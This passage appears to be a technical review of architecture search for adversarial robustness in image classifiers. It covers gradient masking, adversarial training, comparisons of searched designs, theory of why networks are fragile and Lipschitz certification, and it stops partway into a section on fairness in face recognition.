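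Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers never to use FGSM as their only attack, because even a weak form of adversarial training can defeat it by masking gradients. Uesato and colleagues cite the same finding for adversarial training with one-step attacks. Evolution that selects on FGSM could plausibly find the same shortcut by favouring designs on which a single-step attack happens to work badly.

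The *NERO-Net* results fit this explanation. The evolved network classifies 44.76% of all test images correctly under FGSM and about 0.12% under PGD. Its obscurity to FGSM is therefore at least 44.6 percentage points, compared with about 38 for the seed. Its accuracy under FGSM is 6.8 points higher than the seed's, but at most 0.12 points of that gain can be true resistance at that budget.

Masking can also defeat attacks with many steps. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable. Attacks designed to get around these problems broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

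They list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The ordinarily trained *NERO-Net* winner doesn't show the first sign, since PGD fools it far more often than FGSM does. For the L∞ budget, PGD already finds an adversarial example for nearly every image, so the other checks are hardly needed. The masking here affects only the weak attack that guided the search.

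The 8.69% that survives under the L2 budget is harder to judge. Spread evenly over an image, that budget changes each colour value by about 2.3/255, so the evolved design may have some real resistance to small changes. But Valentim and colleagues report only 20 steps of PGD for this network, and DENSER's accuracy under L2 attack kept falling well after 20 steps. More steps, several random starts and a gradient-free attack would show whether the 8.69% is real. Even if it is, the network classifies only about 8% of all test images correctly under this attack, which is worse than guessing.

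Passing all five checks would not prove resistance either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers treat the list as a sufficient test, although some masked networks don't show the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues recommend adapting attacks to each defence, since standard attacks with standard settings were developed against older defences.

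### Could a stronger attack have guided the search?

Valentim and colleagues knew that FGSM would overestimate resistance, but they chose it for its speed and to keep every candidate from scoring nearly zero. Liu and Jin made a similar choice in a search that did use adversarial training. They limited their multi-step attacks to seven steps and left out a stronger attack that reduces almost every network's score to zero.

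The results at a budget of 8/255 support this concern. *NERO-Net* measures fitness on 3,500 images. A network with the winner's final accuracy would classify about 3,270 of them correctly, and with 0.13% surviving PGD, about four would remain. When accuracy under attack is this low, the fitness formula multiplies it by about 17, so one more surviving image would raise the score by 0.005. The search would then be choosing designs based on a few images that survived by chance.

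A search could avoid this by keeping the strong attack and reducing the perturbation budget. The designs that Jung and colleagues tested still differed widely under APGD at 1/255, so a fitness score based on APGD at that budget would have separated them. It would also have been much harder to raise through gradient masking.

Speed doesn't seem to be a decisive objection to including attacks in selection. Twenty steps of PGD on 3,500 images require 70,000 gradient computations. Candidates that used their full 30 minutes trained for about 50 epochs on 43,000 images, which required over two million gradient computations. The attack would therefore add only a few per cent to the computation needed to evaluate such a candidate, although it would add a larger share for those that trained for ten minutes.

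This would better test which designs are less fragile after ordinary training. It probably wouldn't produce a network that withstands attacks at 8/255, because resistance at 1/255 may disappear entirely as the attack budget grows.

### Adversarial training of the evolved design

Valentim and colleagues also trained the winner and the seed adversarially for 200 epochs, using seven-step PGD at 8/255. They did this after the search, so it tests whether a design selected under ordinary training is also a good starting point for adversarial training. The table again includes only images that each network first classified correctly.

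| Attack, after adversarial training | NSGA-Net seed | *NERO-Net* winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.89 | 84.08 |
| FGSM, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 64.93 | 60.09 |
| 20 steps of PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 50.75 | 44.69 |
| AutoAttack, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 47.13 | 40.40 |
| 20 steps of PGD, L2 budget of 0.5 | 64.45 | 72.83 |
| Two attacks from AutoAttack, L2 budget of 0.5 | 60.79 | 70.98 |

Adversarial training raised the winner's accuracy under PGD from 0.13% to 44.69%, a far larger improvement than the search had achieved. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these figures, because after the two gradient-based APGD attacks in AutoAttack had run, the other two attacks, including the gradient-free Square attack, lowered the winner's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

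After adversarial training, the winner's accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.96% over the whole test set, compared with about 40% for the seed. The abstract gives the winner's overall accuracy as 40%, but that figure covers only images the network classified correctly before the attack. The winner was also less resistant than the seed under FGSM, the attack the search had used to select it.

Valentim and colleagues offer two explanations. The winner has almost eight times as many weights as the seed, so it may need more data and training. The training recipe, which they kept the same for fairness, may also suit smaller networks better. In preliminary experiments with ordinary training, they found that evolving the training settings for a fixed architecture measurably affected accuracy under attack, and they expect the same of adversarial training.

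Both explanations are plausible, but neither easily accounts for the L2 results. A network that had trained too little should do worse under both L∞ and L2 attacks, yet the winner beats the seed by about ten points under L2 attack and has almost the same clean accuracy. Valentim and colleagues see this as a benefit of selecting for L∞ resistance and argue that it makes up for the weaker L∞ result. Since they compared only two designs, which differ in size, depth and connections, any of these differences could explain the L2 gain.

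They also acknowledge that the best design under ordinary training may not be the best under another kind of training. The ranking of these two designs did reverse, at least for the L∞ attacks.

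## What does architecture add once networks are trained on attacked images?

After ordinary training, strong attacks at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 defeat almost every network, so a better architecture makes little measurable difference. Adversarial training raises most CIFAR-10 networks to between 35% and 50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Differences between architectures can then be measured, but they are much smaller than the effect of the training itself, and part of the gain that studies credit to architecture comes from how well they trained the comparison networks. All attacks below use the 8/255 budget unless stated otherwise, and attacked accuracy is calculated over all test images, as is conventional.

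### How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss on the worst alteration of each image that the budget permits, which makes it a min-max problem. Finding the worst alteration exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD, usually in seven steps. For each batch, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack is recomputed for each batch because a network trained on a stored set of adversarial images can learn to classify those images correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones.

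Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs seven extra gradient computations per weight update, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, put it at more than ten times with the settings common in this field. Liu and Jin report about 80 hours for one network on CIFAR-10.

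Training on attacked images also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) trained seven designs on CIFAR-10, both with and without attacked images. Accuracy on unaltered images was 10 to 12 points lower for all seven when they were trained on attacked images, with ResNet-18 falling from 95.84% to 84.09%.

### How the searches score a design

Fully training 1,000 candidates at 80 hours each would take one machine about nine years. Every search therefore uses a shortcut, scoring candidates on something quicker to measure than the fully trained network's resistance to attack.

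Liu and Jin shortened the training in their evolutionary search by giving each of 1,500 candidates 15 epochs on 10,000 images and using a fast form of adversarial training that takes one attack step. The search selected candidates by their error on unaltered images and their error under one attack drawn at random from five. Because some attacks are stronger than others, it measured the second error relative to the results of 18 hand-designed networks under the same attack.

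They also evolved a design for clean accuracy alone and gave it the same final training. Few studies isolate the effect of including attacks in the fitness function, as this comparison does. Under seven-step PGD, the design evolved for clean accuracy had 36.97% accuracy. The four designs selected for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack averaged only one point higher. The best of them had 39.71%, and the other three ranged from 36.21% to 38.28%.

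One of the five attacks, BIM, seems not to have worked. BIM is PGD without the random start, and in this study it took the same seven steps. It left the best design with 74.40% accuracy, whereas a single step of FGSM left it with 42.55%. About a fifth of the scores that guided the search may therefore have come from an almost ineffective attack.

Liu and Jin report that, after longer training, their best design reached 58.41% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, ten points more than a ResNet. They didn't run AutoAttack, which is needed to confirm the result. The design lost only one point between FGSM and 50 steps of PGD, while the ResNet lost seven, and such a small drop can be a sign of gradient masking. The baselines in their table are also a problem, because three figures for a WideResNet-34 are identical to those that *When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports for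 a different network, WideResNet-28-10.

In *ResNet-GA*, Wang, Liao and Liu (2026) evolved the number of filters in each stage of a small ResNet. They trained candidates on a mixture of unaltered and stored adversarial images, so this isn't min-max adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best evolved design reached 22.9% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 20.9% for ResNet-32, but a design evolved without attacked images reached 22.5%. On Mini-ImageNet, the design evolved with FGSM images was less accurate under FGSM than the one evolved without them (28.4% against 30.9%). The paper reports no PGD or AutoAttack results.

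Another shortcut is to share weights between candidates. Guo and colleagues adversarially trained one large network containing every candidate, then drew 1,000 designs from it at random. They trained each design for three more epochs and measured its accuracy under PGD attack. They didn't use evolution because they wanted to learn what resistant designs have in common. They used the results to build a set of networks called RobNets.

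Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, added evolution to this method. Their program estimated each candidate's clean error and FGSM error from a fifth of the validation images. A separate model provided a third score by predicting the candidate's performance on the full validation set. After three days of search and full adversarial training, the best of the six designs they report had 52.7% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, against 51.5% for ResNet-18. It had half as many weights, and its clean accuracy was also 1.2 points higher. When they retrained the designs on other datasets, all six beat ResNet-18 on house numbers, by 4 to 17 points, but five did worse than it on CIFAR-100.

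In *Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2022) also trained a shared network adversarially, but chose the design by gradient descent. Their search method, RNAS, limits how much an attack can change the network's internal features. It measures this change by comparing the distribution of each cell's outputs on unaltered and attacked images.

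Mok and colleagues kept adversarial training out of the search altogether and used it only on the winner. Their search trains the shared network in the ordinary way and penalises designs with a large value of

$$\lVert \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \rVert$$

where z is the direction of an FGSM step and h its length. A large value means that the slope of the loss changes quickly around the image, which they expect to make a network easier to attack.

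The researchers also tried the more obvious method of choosing the design by its loss on attacked images. After adversarial training, these designs had 46% to 49% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 53.07% for the design found with the penalty. The researchers suspect that alternating between fitting unaltered and attacked images disrupted the search. Their implementation may be the problem, since RNAS also scores designs partly on attacked images and has good reported results.

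Feng and colleagues score each candidate network from its random initial weights, without training it. The score combines an estimate of how fast the network will learn with an estimate of how sharply its loss curves. They drew 1,000 designs at random from the DARTS search space and adversarially trained only the one with the highest score, which reached 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. The search took about 25 minutes on one GPU. Its result nearly matched that of the gradient-based search by Mok and colleagues, whose design reached 50.05% in their own tests.

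### A stronger baseline shrinks the gain

Four of these papers give results for both ResNet-18 and RobNet-free, the most resistant RobNet. All four used seven-step PGD attacks in training. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack.

| Study | ResNet-18 | RobNet-free | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 45.10 | 52.57 | 7.5 |
| Mok and colleagues | 45.53 | 51.14 | 5.6 |
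| Qian and colleagues | 48.50 | 51.47 | 3.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 51.5 | 52.6 | 1.1 |

RobNet-free scores about the same in every row (its figure in the last row is copied from the first), but ResNet-18 improves by 6.4 points from the top of the table to the bottom. ResNet-18's architecture doesn't change, so the improvement must come mainly from training. Its clean accuracy was also only 78.38% in the first study, compared with 83% to 84% in the other three. The apparent benefit of RobNet-free's architecture therefore shrinks from seven points in the first study to one in the last.

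### Many designs under one recipe

The fairest comparisons train every design in the same way and test it with AutoAttack. Mok and colleagues compared seven designs this way, and Qian and colleagues compared 19. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of some of these designs under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Design | Weights (millions) | Mok and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
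| ResNet-18, hand-designed | 11.2 | 43.22 | 43.43 |
| DenseNet-121, hand-designed | 7.0 | 47.46 | 44.18 |
| AmoebaNet, evolved for clean accuracy | 3.2 | – | 35.32 |
| DARTS, searched for clean accuracy | 3.3 | 46.79 | 39.98 |
| P-DARTS, searched for clean accuracy | 3.4 | 48.52 | 37.22 |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 | 48.56 | 48.06 |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 50.05 | 48.29 |
| RNAS-L | 3.2 | – | 52.34 |

In each study the researchers' own design is the most accurate on attacked images, beating ResNet-18 by 6.8 points in one and 8.9 in the other. Feng and colleagues note that ordinarily trained networks fall to near zero under strong attacks, so adversarial training adds about 43 points for ResNet-18, five or six times what the best searched designs add with the training fixed. The gain from a better design also depends on adversarial training, since without it there would be almost no accuracy under attack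 to improve.

A poor design can lose more accuracy than a good one gains. AmoebaNet and RNAS-L have the same number of weights, but their accuracy differs by 17 points. In Qian and colleagues' results, the four designs with the highest clean accuracy after ordinary training (PC-DARTS, AmoebaNet, DARTS and P-DARTS) are all less accurate than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack after adversarial training. If this is right, evolving a network for accuracy and then training it adversarially is a worse plan than starting from a standard ResNet.

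But the two studies disagree about exactly these designs. P-DARTS scores 11 points worse in one than in the other, a bigger gap than any design's lead over ResNet-18. One possible reason is that Qian and colleagues trained adversarially for 600 epochs. Liu and Jin cite evidence that adversarial training overfits unless it stops early, and some designs may overfit more than others. This is a guess, but training a few of the designs for different lengths of time would test it. Until then, AmoebaNet's low score also deserves caution.

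RNAS-L's 52.34% accuracy under AutoAttack is also in some doubt. Qian and colleagues ran an older attack, C&W, which they say obeyed the same budget, and it reduced this network's accuracy to 45.57%. AutoAttack should have come at least close to that. Either AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples or C&W exceeded the budget. The second seems more likely, because C&W in its usual form has no fixed budget.

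Architecture appears to matter most on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Under 20 steps of PGD, Mok and colleagues report 91.14% accuracy for their adversarially trained design, compared with 69.51% for ResNet-18. They trained both networks adversarially, so their experiment doesn't test their suggestion that a good architecture might be enough on easy datasets without advanced adversarial training. The lead is smaller under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with which Qian and colleagues measured 75.52% for the design and 63.37% for ResNet-18.

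### Do designs keep their rank when the training changes?

If designs ranked the same after ordinary and adversarial training, a search could score candidates using ordinary training, which takes less compute, and train only the winner adversarially. The winner of the *NERO-Net* search lost its lead over the seed network under L∞ attack when both were trained adversarially, but a comparison of two designs is too small to show whether rankings generally change.

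*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) introduced a much larger dataset, NAS-RobBench-201, which records the accuracy under attack of 6,466 adversarially trained designs on three image datasets. Jung and colleagues had attacked the same number of designs from the NASBench-201 space after ordinary training, so researchers can compare the two sets of results design by design. The benchmark doesn't cover vision transformers, so its results may not hold for them.

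The smaller studies suggest that a design's rank after ordinary training only partly carries over to adversarial training. Among the seven designs of Mok and colleagues, RobNet-free came last under FGSM after ordinary training, with 36.99% accuracy, but second under AutoAttack after adversarial training. The rank correlation between the two orders (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) works out at 0.32. For the 19 designs of Qian and colleagues, it is 0.52. There, P-DARTS drops from fourth to 16th and RobNet-free climbs from 18th to fifth.

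FGSM was the only attack used on the ordinarily trained networks, so the change of attack may explain some of the reshuffling in both calculations. A stronger attack would probably not have helped, because at this budget it would have left nearly every network with accuracy close to zero.

Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their score. In a set of 223 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant designs had higher scores. But on the ordinarily trained networks of Jung and colleagues, the score's correlation with accuracy under APGD disappeared as the attack budget grew. Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinarily trained networks are uninformative under strong attacks.

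They also tested MGM, an earlier score that other researchers designed to predict clean accuracy. Among the adversarially trained networks, it had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on attacked images. This agrees with the poor results of designs selected for accuracy in Qian and colleagues' tests, and suggests that searching for clean accuracy may favour designs that benefit less from adversarial training.

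### Rules that a designer could apply by hand

A designer with rules for what makes a network respond well to adversarial training wouldn't need a search. Guo and colleagues looked for such rules in their 1,000 sampled designs, which averaged 50.3% accuracy under PGD. They fitted a simple linear classifier to tell the 300 most resistant designs from the 300 least resistant, using a list of each network's connections. It sorted 98.7% of them correctly, and almost every connection made it more likely to class a network as resistant. Their first rule is therefore to connect the layers densely.

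This rule partly reflects network size. Each connection in the search space can carry a convolution, a plain copy of its input, or both, and the density measure counts all of these. A denser design therefore tends to have more convolutions and more weights.

Comparing networks of similar size helps to separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Guo and colleagues enlarged one densely connected RobNet from 6.9 to 33.4 million weights. Its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD rose by one point, to 50.26%, while its clean accuracy rose by seven. WideResNet-28-10, with 36.5 million weights, reached 46.90% under the same attack, so at this size the arrangement of layers made a difference of over three points.

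Their second rule is that small networks should have convolutions between consecutive layers instead of on connections that skip ahead. Jung and colleagues' data on ordinarily trained networks also support this rule, because the most resistant designs stack convolutions one after another.

The evidence on depth and skip connections is less consistent. Pang and colleagues made DARTS harder to attack after ordinary training by deepening its cells, but Mok and colleagues compared twelve designs and found that neither depth nor width was clearly related to resistance to attack. Their more resistant designs generally had fewer skip connections and pooling layers and more convolutions. Most of the 100 designs that Feng and colleagues scored highest have no skip connections, but Feng and colleagues warn that their score may be wrong about these designs. The score is calculated only from initial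 weights, so it doesn't account for how skip connections help during training.

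## Why does ordinary training leave networks fragile?

A classifier reads thousands of numbers at once, and an attacker can change all of them a little. Suppose a very simple classifier computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 image, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one colour value by 8/255, or about 0.031, moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one moves the score by

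$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

That is enough to turn a fairly clear "cat" with a score of 0.5 into a "dog".

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, typically by about 0.017, because most of the effects cancel when each value goes up or down by 8/255 at random. The attack changes the score 55 times as much (the square root of 3,072), and this ratio grows with the size of the image. A classifier can therefore classify noisy images well and still fail under attack.

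Deep networks are not linear, but small effects can add up in them too. In some simple cases, theorists have proved that a network could avoid this problem, but that ordinary training still produces a fragile one.

### A robust network exists, but training finds a fragile one

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The second layer adds some of these results and subtracts others, and the sign of the total gives the class.

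They illustrate their result with a small dataset of d training examples, each with d inputs. Example i has the value √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples are positive and half are negative. If d is 3,072, any two examples are about 78 apart in Euclidean distance, which leaves plenty of room for a robust classifier.

The table compares two networks that both classify every example correctly, with an output of exactly 1 or −1. Each has one neuron per example.

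| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the neuron's own input | 2/√d | 1/√d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron's sum on its own example | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron's sum on any other example | −1 | 0 |
| L2 change that flips the class, for d = 3,072 | At least 27.7 | 2.8 |

In the robust network, the other neurons are well below zero, and no change smaller than √d/2 can activate any of them. In the fragile network they are exactly at zero, so a slight change can activate them. To flip a positive example, the attacker adds 0.07 to each of the 1,536 inputs that belong to negative examples. Each corresponding neuron subtracts only 0.0013 from the output, but together they subtract 2, which lowers the output from 1 to −1. The required change stays at 2.8 however large d is, while the robust network's tolerance grows with √d.

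Training tends towards the second kind of network because of what happens after it has classified every example correctly. The loss can still fall if the outputs become more confident, so the weights keep growing. Vardi and colleagues use an earlier theorem on the direction in which they grow. It approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

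Here N is the network, θ contains its weights and biases, and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, either 1 or −1. The problem is to find the smallest weights and biases that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. In the example, the squares of the weights and biases add up to 6,148 for the robust network and 3,073 for the fragile one, mainly because it has no biases.

Training may not reach the smallest weights, since other solutions can also satisfy the first-order conditions. Vardi and colleagues therefore prove that every network satisfying these conditions is fragile. Under the conditions, each neuron's weights must be a combination of the training examples. The researchers add up all the positive examples, subtract all the negative ones, and then subtract a small multiple of the result from a positive example. This lowers the sums in neurons that count towards the positive class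 and raises them in neurons that count against it. The first part of the change brings the opposing neurons up to zero, and the rest lowers the network's output until its sign flips.

If the classes are balanced, the change needed is at most on the order of √(d/m), where m is the number of examples, whereas a robust network could withstand changes on the order of √d. The same change, with its sign reversed for the negative class, works on every training example and for every network that satisfies the conditions.

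The proof rests on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the loss is the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the similar exponential loss.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and classifies every example correctly.
- All examples have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other.
- There are few examples compared with the number of inputs.

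The last assumption is the most restrictive. For random inputs, it allows roughly √d examples. That would be around 55 for CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets, with up to 1,000 input dimensions and about 31,600 random examples. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single change much smaller than √d flipped the classification of all of these.

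### Fragile on new inputs too

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result from training examples to new inputs and much larger datasets. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one class, with centres nearly at right angles to each other. They prove that training produces a network that classifies new inputs correctly with high probability, even if it has far more weights than there are examples. In the same setting, a change of the order of √(d/k) flips the classification of almost every new input, provided each class has a fair share of the clusters. With 100 clusters, this change is a tenth of √d, up to a constant factor.

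Here too, a network can be accurate without being fragile. One with a single neuron per cluster withstands changes of up to √d/8. Near any input, only the neuron for that input's cluster is active, so the output responds to changes in just one direction. The trained network responds to changes in the directions of all k clusters at once, much as the weighted sum at the start of this section responds to every colour value. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are compact, the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, is also accurate and much more robust than the trained network.

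Both theorems hold for any number of neurons. Vardi and colleagues also varied the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, and the size of the smallest successful change stayed nearly the same. This matters for architecture search because the number of filters in a layer is one of the main things a search can alter. Size may still be necessary, since Frei and colleagues cite results by Bubeck and Sellke which suggest that a network needs many weights to fit its training data while responding slowly to changes in the input. But having enough weights doesn't ensure that training will produce such a network.

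### How far the proofs reach

The proofs only partly cover the designs that searches produce, which have many layers and, in most cases, skip connections. The first step, from training to the small-weight conditions, applies to any homogeneous ReLU network, meaning one whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all its weights are multiplied by c. Skip connections usually break this property because the skip path and the path through the layers scale differently. The second step, from those conditions to fragility, covers only two-layer networks. Vardi and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

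The theorems therefore can't explain why strong attacks reduce most searched networks to near-zero accuracy. But they do show that any search that scores trained networks may discard an architecture as fragile because ordinary training never reaches the weights that would make it robust.

### Signals that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the input can destroy.

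An invented example shows how a pattern can be both useful for classification and easy to reverse. Suppose each colour value in cat photographs is on average 0.02 above or below a neutral level, following a fixed pattern, and dog photographs have the opposite pattern. Independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides the pattern from a person looking at the photographs. A guess from one value is right 54% of the time, but a classifier that combines the evidence from all 3,072 values is almost never wrong. Because a change of 8/255 to each value is larger than 0.02, an attacker can reverse the whole pattern without a person noticing, and the classifier then gets over 99% of the images wrong.

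The clustered data of Frei and colleagues contain such a signal. The direction that fools the trained network is the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones. A linear classifier that uses only this direction is right with high probability, so the attack works by overriding real evidence about the class.

The two explanations differ over how much accuracy a network must lose to avoid fragility. In the clustered data, a robust network loses almost none, so the fragility comes from the solution that training finds. If real images contain fragile signals that add information, a network that ignores them should be less accurate. The drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training fits the second explanation, although it could have other causes. Each explanation may be right for different data.

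An architecture search that changes only the architecture leaves the fragile signals in the data and keeps a loss that rewards using them. If it also selects by clean accuracy, it favours designs that use these signals well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) presents these signals as the reason adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different architectures. If so, many architectures learn the same signals, and a new design is likely to learn them too.

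The choice of architecture could still help. Architectures may differ in which signals they extract most easily, which could be why the designs that Jung and colleagues attacked with perturbations of 1/255 varied so much in robustness. An architecture that made fragile signals hard to use would be more resistant to attack, but a search that selects only for clean accuracy would not favour it.

### Layers that limit how fast the output can change

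The strongest counterexample to the view that resistance must come from training is a network whose layers cannot amplify a change. A function F is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In a 1-Lipschitz classifier, an L2 change of size r to the image moves the list of class scores by at most r. For the attacker, the best use of that movement is to lower the top score by r/√2 and raise the second by r/√2. This narrows the gap between them by √2·r. If the gap was g, the answer cannot change as long as

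$$r < \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For a gap of 0.7, the guaranteed radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.495. No attack within that distance, known or unknown, can succeed. Computing this guarantee, called a certificate, takes one ordinary run of the network. The certificate covers only the stability of the answer, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image also gets one.

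Ordinary convolutional networks also have a Lipschitz constant L and a guaranteed radius of g/(L√2), but this is of little use. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for large networks. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a safe estimate, but it is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the estimate is about a million, and even a gap of 70 would guarantee a radius of only 0.00005.

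A designer can avoid this by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. ReLU already meets this condition. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, one method divides the matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Another allows only orthogonal matrices, which preserve length exactly. Gradient descent still sets the weights, but every network it can produce is 1-Lipschitz.

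Brau and colleagues also describe a method that adds a penalty to the loss to keep the matrices close to orthogonal. The penalty only approximates the limit, and it is a specialised training objective, so the method doesn't show what architecture can do alone.

### Certified accuracies in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size. Attacked accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certified accuracy is a lower bound, since some images without a large enough certificate may still withstand every attack.

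In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the best recent results. Their hand-designed network uses orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions with operations that shift parts of the image sideways, up or down. They trained some versions on additional images from a generative model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with L2 radii.

| Dataset | Weights (millions) | Unaltered images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
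|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The three radii correspond to gaps of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so an image with a gap of 0.7 would count in every column. The radii are small relative to the L∞ budget used in most of the attack studies. A certificate would need a radius of 1.74 and a gap of about 2.5 to cover every L∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image, so the figures in these columns can't be compared with accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

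### The loss still decides how large the certificates are

The architecture makes a certificate valid but doesn't make it large. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network may be "certifiable but useless" if its training takes no account of the gap between scores, because its certificates will be close to zero. Researchers therefore train these networks with losses that reward wide gaps. One is a version of cross-entropy:

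$$\ell = t\,\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{(F_j(x) - F_y(x) + m)/t}\Big)$$

F_y(x) is the score of the correct class y, and F_j(x) is the score of each rival class. The margin m counts against the correct class, so that class must lead by more to get the same loss. The temperature t affects which images training concentrates on. Suppose there are two classes, m is zero, and the correct class leads by 0.7 on one image and trails by 0.2 on another. At t = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores is only 1.7 times as large for the misclassified image as for the correct one, so much of the training goes into widening existing leads. At t = 0.1, it is nearly 1,000 times as large. Raising the temperature therefore shifts training from accuracy towards large certificates.

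Hu and colleagues show the size of this effect on ImageNet. They trained the same design, with two billion weights, for two different radii:

| Radius targeted in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Changing the training settings but not the architecture lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. So even here, where the architecture provides the guarantee, the training objective largely determines the balance between accuracy and certified radius.

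### What this means for a search

The searches described so far cannot put a limit on how strongly a layer amplifies a change, because ordinary training can set the weights to any values. A search may find a design that training happens to harm less, but the search space does not guarantee this.

Adding 1-Lipschitz layers to the search space wouldn't be enough if the fitness function still rewarded only clean accuracy. The table's best certified network trained without generated images reaches 85.0% on CIFAR-10, while the evolved NSGA-Net design that seeded the *NERO-Net* search reaches 95.55% after ordinary training. Selection would therefore probably remove the constrained layers within a few generations.

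To keep the guarantee, the search designers would have to allow only Lipschitz-constrained layers. This would exclude standard attention, the central operation of transformers, which has no Lipschitz limit. The search could then use certified accuracy as its fitness measure, which takes little compute and cannot be inflated by gradient masking. The candidates would still need a loss that rewards wide gaps between class scores, or the search would have few useful certificates to select for.

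## Does search improve fairness, calibration or performance on other tasks?

A good design has more room to improve fairness and calibration than robustness to attacks, because fairness and calibration depend on a network's average behaviour over ordinary inputs, not on the worst input an attacker can find. In face recognition, a searched network was more accurate and slightly fairer than hand-designed networks trained with bias-reducing methods. But the search wasn't evolutionary, and it chose training settings as well as the architecture. The evidence on calibration is less encouraging, because designs that are well calibrated on one dataset are often poorly calibrated on another.

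### A search for fairer face recognition

Engineers usually pick the most accurate architecture first and then try to reduce its bias. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2022) asked whether the bias comes from the architecture itself. They studied face identification, where a system takes a photograph of a person and looks for another photograph of the same person in a large gallery. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system picks the gallery photograph whose list is nearest to that of the first photograph.

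Their main fairness measure uses ranks. A photograph has rank 0 if the nearest match shows the same person, and rank 3 if photographs of other people take the first three places. The rank disparity over a set of men's photographs M and women's photographs W is

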